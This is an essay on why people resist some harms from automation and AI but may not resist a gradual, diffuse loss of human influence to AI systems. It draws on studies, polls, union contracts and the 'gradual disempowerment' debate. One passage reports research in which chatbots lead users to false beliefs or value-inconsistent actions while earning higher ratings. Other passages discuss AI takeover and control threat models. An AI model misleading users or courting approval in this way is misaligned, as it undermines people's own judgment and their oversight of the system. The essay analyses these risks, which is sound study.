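Suppose one person would have had a 40 percent chance of working on an assembly line, with an automation score of 0.8, and a 60 percent chance of working in a shop, with a score of 0.3. The average score, weighted by these chances, is 0.50. For a neighbor with a 10 percent chance of assembly work and a 90 percent chance of shop work, it is 0.35. If the country adopts robots twice as fast, the gap in exposure to automation between the two neighbors doubles.

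People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to the researchers' university, Bocconi. This is a large difference because these parties averaged only about 5 percent support in the sample. Dolan (2022) reports in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* that exposure also raised support for the radical left, but by less.

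The measure predicts who was vulnerable to robots but doesn't record who lost a job to one. Voters may not have known that robots were affecting them. Cheap imports can ruin a whole district's economy, but firms that buy robots are often doing well, so the winners and losers may live in the same district. That makes the losses harder to see, and losses from AI in offices could be hard to see for the same reason.

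### Why people vote instead of campaigning

These studies measured votes, donations and attitudes but not attempts to organize, so we should be careful about concluding that workers voted instead of campaigning. Attempts to organize are harder to count than votes because, unlike election results, there are no published records of the unions and protest groups that workers thought about starting.

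There are still good reasons to expect voting to be the more common response. The government sets the date and counts the ballots, so a voter doesn't have to find anyone else who has lost a job. Voters also don't have to agree on a cause. The 1,000 bookkeepers could all vote against the government even if some blame software and others blame India, but to campaign together they would first have to agree on a demand. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the robot study, found that exposure made people less confident that they could influence politics, which would discourage them from doing anything more demanding than voting.

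American law has also made it easier to act against imports than against machines. Companies and unions can petition for duties on unfairly cheap foreign goods. Until 2022, small groups of workers who lost their jobs to imports could apply for retraining and income support under a federal program. Workers who lose their jobs to software have no similar procedure.

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments to test whether voters oppose trade and immigration because they don't realize how many jobs automation replaces. Telling people about the threat from automation made them no less opposed to globalization and no more supportive of policies to prepare workers for disruption, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation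 was by far the bigger threat to jobs.

The information did change what Zhang's participants believed about automation. They may have disliked immigration and imports for reasons unrelated to jobs. But reading about a risk is different from losing a job, and knowing the cause may matter more to people who have already lost one. In another survey experiment, people who said they had lost jobs to robots or foreign competition were more likely to support nationalist policies, but this difference disappeared when they learned the cause of the job losses.

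Researchers disagree about what workers threatened by automation want. In an experiment reported in Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. By contrast, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found that worried people tended to favor slowing technological change but showed little sign of wanting more compensation.

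An intention to join a union is also weak evidence of organized resistance. In an American workplace without a union, a majority of workers must usually vote for one before it can bargain with the employer. The number of supporters required therefore grows in proportion to the workforce, the case in which Battaglini and Palfrey's model predicts the worst outcomes for large groups. Stanig, who co-wrote the robot study, told Dolan he suspected that the decline of unions was partly why economic distress had led people to the radical right.

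### What parties offer to worried workers

A vote against automation needs a party that opposes it. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analyzed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than 1 percent of speeches were about AI and work. When speakers did propose a response, this is what they mentioned:

| Response to AI at work | Share of mentions |
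|---|---|
| Investing in AI and helping firms adopt it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting its use | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensating people who lose out | 2.3% |

The radical left supported restrictions on AI most strongly. The radical right sided with mainstream conservatives and liberals, who mostly presented AI as an opportunity. If AI pushes workers towards the radical right, as robots seem to have done, many will vote for parties that want more AI. Such parties can still appeal to insecure workers by talking about immigration and national decline.

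The study's figure for compensation may understate what parties would do for people who lose their jobs. Higher unemployment benefits would help workers displaced by AI, but the study would not count a speech in favor of them unless the speaker mentioned AI.

Compensation may also fail to satisfy people who value their jobs for more than the pay. For *What is Work For?* (2026), Julian Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with DeepMind's support. A fifth of workers said they would keep their jobs even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary to leave.

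Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to see the system as "rigged". The link was strongest among people who worked mainly for purpose, company or status rather than money. Fear of AI may not have caused the pessimism, since gloomy people may expect the worst from both technology and politics. Whatever its cause, pessimism about the whole system seems more likely to lead to a protest vote than to a specific demand about software.

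### Fear of losing a job and actually losing one

In a survey of Americans and Germans by Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), most respondents saw automation and digital technology as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. A poll could therefore show widespread alarm about AI even though most workers see no personal reason to act.

Several studies have found little or no correlation between how easily machines could do someone's job and how much risk that person perceives, so the people who worry about automation may not be the ones most at risk. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of employers' plans for AI, cites research in which workers underestimated how easily their own occupations could be automated.

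Suppose AI will displace 200 of 1,000 workers, and 250 of the 1,000 are worried about losing their jobs. If worry is unrelated to actual risk, only 50 of the displaced workers will have been worried, and the other 150 will be surprised. This is a serious problem for organizers because striking is workers' main way to resist displacement, and those 150 won't realize they were at risk until they no longer have jobs and can't strike.

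### What Hollywood writers won

The Writers Guild of America acted before AI had replaced many of its members. About 11,500 film and television writers went on strike in May 2023 and stayed out for 148 days. Pay and the effects of streaming were their main concerns, but AI became a prominent issue as well. The resulting contract set several rules:

- Studios can't treat AI as a writer or its output as source material. This stops a studio from generating a first draft and then paying a writer the lower fee for a rewrite.
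- Studios can't require writers to use AI, although a writer may use it with the studio's consent.
- Studios have to tell a writer if any material they provide came from AI.
- The guild kept the right to argue that studios may not use its members' scripts to train AI.

The writers had many of the advantages that Olson described. Their guild dated to the 1930s and already decided screen credits, collected payments for reruns and negotiated health insurance. The major studios bargained together, so the writers faced a single opponent. They could add AI to their guild's demands instead of building a new organization to fight it.

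The studios may also have given up little, because in 2023 AI could not write a script they would want to film. The rules will be harder to defend when studios can save money by using AI scripts. They also bind only companies that have signed the contract, so anyone else can still use AI to make competing films.

The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract set a minimum number of writers for many series, but it couldn't guarantee work because it didn't control how many series studios made. The number of television writing jobs fell by 42 percent in the 2023–24 season, according to the guild, as studios made fewer shows and the strike halted production.

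In December 2024, the guild tried to use its position on training by urging the studios to take legal action against technology companies that had trained AI on its members' work. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney the following June, but over pictures of their characters rather than the writers' scripts.

The writers' 2023 contract was due to expire in May 2026, and they approved a new one on April 24 without another strike. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that actors approved theirs in June, with protections against synthetic performers. Only about 19 percent of eligible actors voted, but the contract also protects those who didn't. Directors ratified a deal that month too. *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump* (Ray, 2026) describes it as an attempt to protect jobs during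 a historic slump.

All three contracts last four years instead of the usual three. According to the actors' union magazine, SAG-AFTRA (2026), the studios wanted the extra year for stability, and the union accepted only after the studios made it worthwhile. This shows how the threat of a strike can win concessions without a strike. But AI could change a great deal in four years, and by agreeing to longer contracts, the unions have made it harder to respond before 2030.

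### Why call center workers are in a weaker position

In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such declines in any earlier quarter since 2009.

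In middle-income countries, call center employment used to move in line with other office work, but after ChatGPT's release it stalled or declined while other office work kept growing. AI is probably part of the reason. Half of the call center workers who left in these countries went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

However, the industry can shrink at this rate with few dismissals. In the United States, between 30 and 45 percent of contact center workers leave each year, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). At 40 percent turnover, a center with 1,000 workers loses 400 a year. If it hires 380 replacements, it shrinks by 2 percent, close to the recent global rate, without having to dismiss anyone.

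High turnover also gives workers less reason to start a union. If 40 percent of the staff leave each year, the average job lasts about two and a half years. A worker who spends a year organizing may leave before the first contract, and most of the benefit will go to people who have not yet been hired.

Workers may also find it hard to tell why their jobs disappeared. An American call center may close because a chatbot answers the calls, because the company has moved them abroad, or because AI makes it easier to move them. In an interview with Fortune (2026), economist Emma Harrington suggested that better language technology could increase trade in this kind of labor. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, although The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes entry-level opportunities as a challenge.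 American workers may therefore blame foreign competition for the loss of jobs that AI helped to move, and Filipino workers may not yet see AI as a threat.

Some call center workers have a union. The Communications Workers of America, which represents staff at several phone companies, backed a US Senate bill in 2025 that would discourage companies from moving call centers abroad. It would also make them disclose when a customer is dealing with AI and offer a transfer to a person in the United States. The bill treats foreign workers and AI as parts of the same problem, so its supporters don't have to agree on which is to blame.

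Besides being better organized than call center workers, writers have scarce skills and famous colleagues, and studios can't replace them within a few weeks. Dockworkers have little fame, but they can close a port. Their union on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in 2024, with automation as a central issue, and its next contract kept a ban on fully automated equipment. A strong union lets workers act on their interests, which don't always lead them to oppose AI. Building unions, for example, support data centers.

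The power of a strike lasts only as long as the employer needs the workers. When chatbots handle a tenth of a company's calls, a strike by its staff can still stop the rest. The same strike causes little disruption once chatbots handle nine-tenths of the calls, and a union founded at that point has little to bargain with.

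## How far the erosion of human influence by AI would be resisted

An employer who no longer needs workers can ignore their strike. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies, arguing that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't function without people. Companies needed labor, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures that left their members unable to work or raise children tended to die out. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people. This is the mechanism behind gradual disempowerment, and it doesn't require any AI system to seize power.

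Competition would drive the erosion of human influence. A company that keeps human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government that waits for its officials may fall behind a rival that acts on AI advice within minutes. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and governments that resist this pressure to be displaced by those that don't.

### Losing influence while getting richer

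Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose most of their share of influence but may live better than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer be sure of meeting even their basic needs.

Suppose people receive 90 percent of the income in a $100 trillion economy. If the economy grows tenfold and their share falls to 18 percent, they have twice as much to spend, but more than four-fifths of the income now goes elsewhere. Most people would notice the extra money long before they noticed the smaller share. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2025 that the short run will probably look very good for the average person. He expects the danger to come later, when land or energy becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it.

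*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a route in which people keep their formal powers but delegate one decision after another until those powers exist only on paper. It separates how much influence people have from the chance that they could never regain it. A society that has handed over a great deal of influence can still recover if its members have a realistic way to take it back, so whether they would resist matters as much as how much they have lost.

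People might notice AI eroding their influence and coordinate to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressure on one system spreads to the others. For example, voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence policy and public opinion, then grow richer under the policies they win. This argument gives more reason to think that resistance could fail than that people wouldn't notice.

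### Four parts of the process

Gradual disempowerment combines several losses, some much more likely than others to provoke resistance. The table gives judgments rather than measurements because most of these losses have not yet happened on a large scale. Each cell gives the reason for its placing.

| Feature | Lost work | Decisions delegated in firms and government | Culture made by machines | States that don't depend on taxpayers |
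|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each loss | Large, because most households live on wages | Usually small, because few decisions change a life, but large for someone refused care or parole | Small, because people still choose what to watch and read | Small while benefits continue, but extreme if the state stops paying |
| Number of people | Many, because AI can do tasks found in most offices | Nearly everyone, because everyone deals with firms and officials | Nearly everyone, because people share a culture | Every citizen, because all rely on the same state |
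| Visibility | High for dismissals, low for hiring that never happens | Low, because a person may still sign the decision | Mixed, because one fake song is easier to spot than a change in taste | Low, because few people read about the sources of public revenue |
| Traceability | Moderate, because the employer is known but the cause is disputable | Moderate for one decision, low for the trend, because thousands of bodies delegate separately | Low, because audiences, companies and software all shape the result | Low, because the change follows from a shift in income and needs no vote |
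| Suddenness | Mixed, because each dismissal has a date but the total builds over years | Slow, because organizations hand over one task at a time | Slow, because old and new works circulate together | Slow, because the tax base shifts over many budgets |

Job loss seems most like the harms people have fought before, although displaced workers seem more likely to vote in protest than to campaign. The state's independence from taxpayers may be the most dangerous of the four, because it does people almost no harm until it leaves them with little protection.

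The loss of human influence through delegation is especially hard to see. A loan officer who used to overrule the software on one application in five, and now overrules it on one in a thousand, still signs every form. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces may not detect such small losses of control until they have given up their authority, and suggests tracking them over long periods. Published figures on how often people overrule AI might help campaigners as blood tests for lead did, by giving them a record that stays fixed when people's sense of what is normal changes.

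### A share of influence too small to miss

In a country of 200 million adults, an equal share of influence is one part in 200 million. If people lose 90 percent of their influence to machines, each person's share falls to one part in two billion. Nobody could feel that difference in daily life. Even today, a majority of citizens can't reliably make a company switch off a particular AI model, so many people may think they have no influence to lose.

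Besides their own share of influence, everyone has an interest in living in a society that humans steer, even if their own vote never decides anything. This is a collective good, because its benefits can't be limited to the people who campaigned for it. It could be worth a great deal to each person, and its value to one person doesn't shrink when others share it.

A large stake doesn't remove the free rider problem, though. Suppose that keeping human influence is worth $10,000 to each of the 200 million adults, and that every dollar given to a campaign raises its chance of success by one in a billion. Each dollar is then worth $2,000 to the group, but only a thousandth of a cent to the person who gives it.

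Donors who care about human influence for its own sake can pay for lawyers and researchers, but their money is less useful for getting millions of people to refuse a convenient product.

### People gain from what weakens them

Unlike Pareto's consumers, who lost a franc and got nothing for it, people who use AI get something they want, often every day. In a survey of 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026, 72 percent had used at least one major AI tool and 27 percent used one daily, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Nearly half of the daily users said they were worried about AI. Some users have little choice, since 31 percent of employed adults said their job required them to use AI.

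Suppose a million people can each save $3,000 worth of time a year by letting AI make decisions for them, but each person who does so weakens human influence, which costs everyone in the group one cent. Each person's own choice gains them $3,000 and loses them a cent. If all million do it, each gains $3,000 and loses $10,000. A person who refuses alone gives up the $3,000 and still loses almost all of the $10,000.

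If people valued the lost influence at only $2,000 each, they would be better off after handing over their decisions, and it wouldn't be irrational for them not to resist. An observer couldn't distinguish this case from one in which people valued their influence more and ended up worse off. We therefore can't infer from widespread use of AI whether people accept the loss of influence or are trapped into it.

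*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines the erosion of human influence in ordinary conversations with chatbots. It uses the term "situational disempowerment" for cases in which AI leads people to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. Companies that use ratings to improve their chatbots could therefore make the problem worse without receiving complaints. The paper also predicts that teams of people and AI will displace people working alone before AI replaces the teams. During that stage, promotions may go to the workers who delegate the most to AI.

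### Losing the means to resist

Most harms leave their victims able to resist politically. A shopper who pays too much for sugar can still vote, strike and refuse to pay taxes. Gradual disempowerment is unusual because it takes away the influence people would use to reverse it.

Taxes are one example. Suppose a government raises $1 trillion a year, $800 billion of it from taxes on wages. A general strike that stops half of all wages for a month costs the government about $33 billion, or 3.3 percent of its revenue. If taxes on wages later raise only $100 billion and taxes on AI companies raise the rest, strikers who make the same sacrifice cost the government only 0.4 percent of its revenue, about an eighth as much.

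Political scientists have studied a similar situation in rentier states, which get much of their revenue from oil or other natural resources rather than from taxing their citizens. In a 2001 study of 113 countries, Michael Ross found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their rulers could keep taxes low, spend generously and pay for strong security forces. Relative disempowerment might look much like this, with comfortable citizens who have little say.

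Evidence that reliance on resources makes countries more authoritarian is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such effect in a 2011 study that followed countries over much longer periods than earlier work. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Citizens of rentier states also sometimes protest. In 2011, protesters in Kuwait, where citizens pay no income tax, stormed parliament, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. These cases suggest that institutions that exist before the money arrives can survive it. But an oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials, which a government with sufficiently capable AI might not need.

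Duvenaud expects activism to become people's only means of influence once they have no work to withhold. If a third of the population is unemployed and can protest all day with AI's help, he thinks governments will restrict protest to prevent collapse. Governments would also lose less by doing so, because they would no longer need citizens to move around freely and go to work. On this view, more resistance could lead to a faster loss of freedom. This is plausible for a government that already feels insecure, but it is speculative, and mass protest has also forced governments to make concessions.

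People may also stop trying before anyone forbids them to. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa studied a valley on the border of Tennessee and Kentucky where a British-owned company held most of the land. The residents were very poor and the company paid little tax, yet for long periods hardly anyone challenged it. Gaventa argued that power had worked in three ways:

- The company and its allies won the open conflicts.
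- They kept many complaints from becoming public issues at all.
- After repeated defeats, people came to see their situation as natural and stopped forming demands.

Crenson's study of Gary's polluted air left open whether silent residents were content or intimidated. Gaventa partly answered this question by looking at what people did when the pressure on them weakened. In the 1970s, the residents he studied began to organize against strip mining and the company's low taxes, with some help from outsiders. This suggests they had not been content before, although the outsiders may also have given them new ideas about what to demand.

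What happened in this valley is a reason to doubt that resistance will grow steadily as people lose more, though we can't judge from one case how common it is. People who lose early fights over AI may conclude that further fights are pointless, and their children may never learn that anyone fought.

### What a protective rule would cost, and whom

A rule that protects human influence by restricting a few AI companies falls under entrepreneurial politics, so Wilson would expect it to fail unless somebody rouses the public. Such a campaign would at least have an identifiable opponent in those companies. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

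If human influence erodes because millions of people delegate decisions to AI, restricting a few companies may not be enough. Suppose a law requires a person to decide every loan application and insurance claim, adding $50 a year to each household's bills and a week to each decision. Both the costs and the benefits would be diffuse, so the politics would be majoritarian and depend on general opinion. Companies would still object, and customers would side with them because they would notice the higher bills and the delays but not the influence they had kept.

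Some rules would instead have concentrated beneficiaries. If the law lets only licensed doctors approve treatments or only human judges pass sentences, doctors and judges have jobs to defend. This is client politics, which Wilson expected to succeed most easily. Existing professions might then preserve some human influence as a by-product of protecting themselves, much as Olson thought associations lobby as a by-product of selling insurance. But that influence would be preserved unevenly, and patients might pay more for worse care.

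### What polls about control measure

Majoritarian politics depends on public opinion, and Americans overwhelmingly favor human control of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten say the government should make keeping AI under human control a priority, with similar support in both parties. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it.

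None of these questions describes gradual disempowerment. People who fear an attack by an AI system fear a harm that has a culprit and probably happens at a specific time. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Neither answer covers a loss that happens while everyone uses AI as intended.

In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent would keep AI out of it entirely. But a loan officer who approves nearly everything the software recommends would satisfy a demand for human supervision, and people may never learn how little the officer decided.

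General concern about AI has also changed little since 2023, even though AI has become far more capable. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 50 percent a year earlier and 52 percent in 2023. People may have adjusted to each advance, or they may have made up their minds in 2023 and seen no reason to change.

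The share of Americans who expect AI to do them more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, and was 53 percent in September, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). This weakens the claim that convenience will keep people from objecting, since many of those who use AI don't seem to think its benefits outweigh its harms.

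Thirty-nine percent of Americans trust neither party to handle AI well, and a politician could try to win them over. But distrust can also lead people to give up on politics, as it seems to have done in the Appalachian valley that John Gaventa studied.

### Would people fight back anyway?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. He points out that the feedback loops in these accounts all make the problem worse, and argues that conflict and countermobilization would provide negative feedback. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to produce similar conflicts, perhaps between "AI-loyalists" whose income depends on the technology and "anti-AI radicals" whom it has excluded.

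He adds that people can respond to a loss before it happens. If enough of them believe that AI will soon take control, their reaction may change how governments and companies develop it, which could keep the prediction from coming true. He calls such a turning point a social singularity.

The objection correctly identifies an important omission. An account that explains in detail why companies will adopt AI, but covers little of what their opponents will do, is likely to overestimate how smoothly adoption will go. Recent strikes, lawsuits and local bans also suggest that the public is not passive.

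However, Jedlička's examples mostly involve concentrated harms. The textile workers knew which machines threatened their wages and who owned them, but they lost after the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine breaking punishable by death. The Swing rioters did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé considered theirs the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century because threshing machines were slow to return. Neither case shows that people will resist a loss they can't see or blame on anyone. Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading, and that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt.

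The timing of a revolt matters because people's leverage falls as AI takes over their work. As a rough illustration, suppose that the pressure people can exert is

pressure = share of people willing to fight × share of work that still needs people

Suppose the pressure people can apply equals the share of them willing to fight multiplied by the share of work they still do. If the share willing to fight always equals the share of work AI has taken over, pressure peaks at 0.25, when AI does half the work. If people react late, so that the share willing to fight is only the square of the share of work taken over, pressure peaks at about 0.15, when AI does two-thirds of the work. In both cases, almost no pressure is left by the time nearly everyone is willing to fight, because people then do very little of the work. This illustration leaves out votes and lawsuits, which don't depend on having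 a job, so it overstates the decline wherever elections and courts still work.

Even intense conflict could fail to protect human influence. A government that fears unrest may buy more surveillance, and two hostile groups may each rely on AI to defeat the other. Jedlička accepts that a suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect a more turbulent process, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep control in the end.

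### Whether everyone loses, or only most people

Other critics doubt that all humans would lose influence. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. What they choose to buy can influence the culture that machines produce. If AI is well aligned, meaning that it does what its users intend, political leaders can also ask it whether they are about to lose power. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite such alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

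Olson's theory supports part of this objection. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies are what Olson calls an intermediate group. Each has an enormous stake and can see whether the others cooperate, so they are much better placed to protect their influence than eight billion people are. But they have no similar reason to protect everybody else's, so even if this objection is correct, most people could still lose nearly all their influence.

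Duvenaud doubts that ownership would reliably protect human influence. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they missed out on most of the new wealth. Kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. But both groups lost their position to other people, and many of their descendants stayed rich, so the comparison is more convincing for relative than for absolute disempowerment.

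If power becomes concentrated, resistance becomes somewhat more likely because there is somebody to blame. The majority who worry more about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents would have recognizable opponents. Those opponents would also have a concentrated interest in winning, which nobody would have in a slow change without beneficiaries.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also suggests waiting, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it, AI can help them respond, and the incentive to act becomes very large if everyone is losing. This argument is reasonable for changes that people can reverse, such as a company's decision to let software screen job applicants. It is less convincing for changes that weaken people's ability to reverse course. A large incentive shared by everyone also doesn't solve the free rider problem, as the $10,000 example shows.

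A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper *Gradual disempowerment* asks what would stop politicians from winning elections by campaigning against an economy that starves people while it builds gold statues for AI gods. Duvenaud predicts in an interview with Wiblin that many politicians will run as defenders of humans but won't have workable ways to slow automation, because doing so would make their country fall behind its rivals. Voters would then choose someone who sounds tougher and be disappointed again.

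Governments and unions seem able to resist some of the harms from AI. New York's governor ruled out a moratorium on large data centers in May but imposed one in July, and a dockworkers' union has kept its ban on fully automated equipment at ports on the East and Gulf coasts. But these measures protect particular people from particular harms. Slowing the replacement of people throughout an economy would cost far more, and might require an agreement among rival countries. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts most of the original argument for gradual disempowerment and knows of no good proposed solution.

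### Can fights over concentrated harms slow the diffuse one?

Data center opponents, authors and unions could unintentionally slow gradual disempowerment by making AI more expensive, but the effect may be small. Suppose the price of having AI do a given job halves every year. If local bans and lawsuits raise that price by 20 percent, AI becomes cheaper than a human worker about three months later than it otherwise would. Opponents would have to double the price to delay this by a year.

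The remedy a campaign chooses probably matters more. Moving a data center to another town leaves the use of AI unchanged, and so does paying authors for copied books. A rule about how AI is used can protect some human influence directly. When a court makes a state explain why it cut someone's home care, officials have to understand the decision well enough to defend it. The Hollywood writers' contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. If many workplaces and agencies adopted such rules, people would keep a part in many decisions, even if no campaign had set out to preserve human influence.

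Settlements can also give former opponents a stake in AI. A town that gets a third of its budget from a data center has reason to worry about the company's profits, as Gary did about U.S. Steel's. Authors who earn regular fees for letting companies train on their work would lose money if training stopped. In both cases, people who suffered a concentrated harm now receive a concentrated benefit, and some of those with the most experience of fighting AI companies begin to support them.

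The organizations may outlast the dispute, however. A residents' group that has beaten one developer has a mailing list, a lawyer and some confidence, all of which residents of the valley Gaventa studied lacked for decades. The group could use them to demand that humans make decisions in the local school or hospital. That will depend on whether someone persuades its members that they have a stake in a loss none of them can feel yet.
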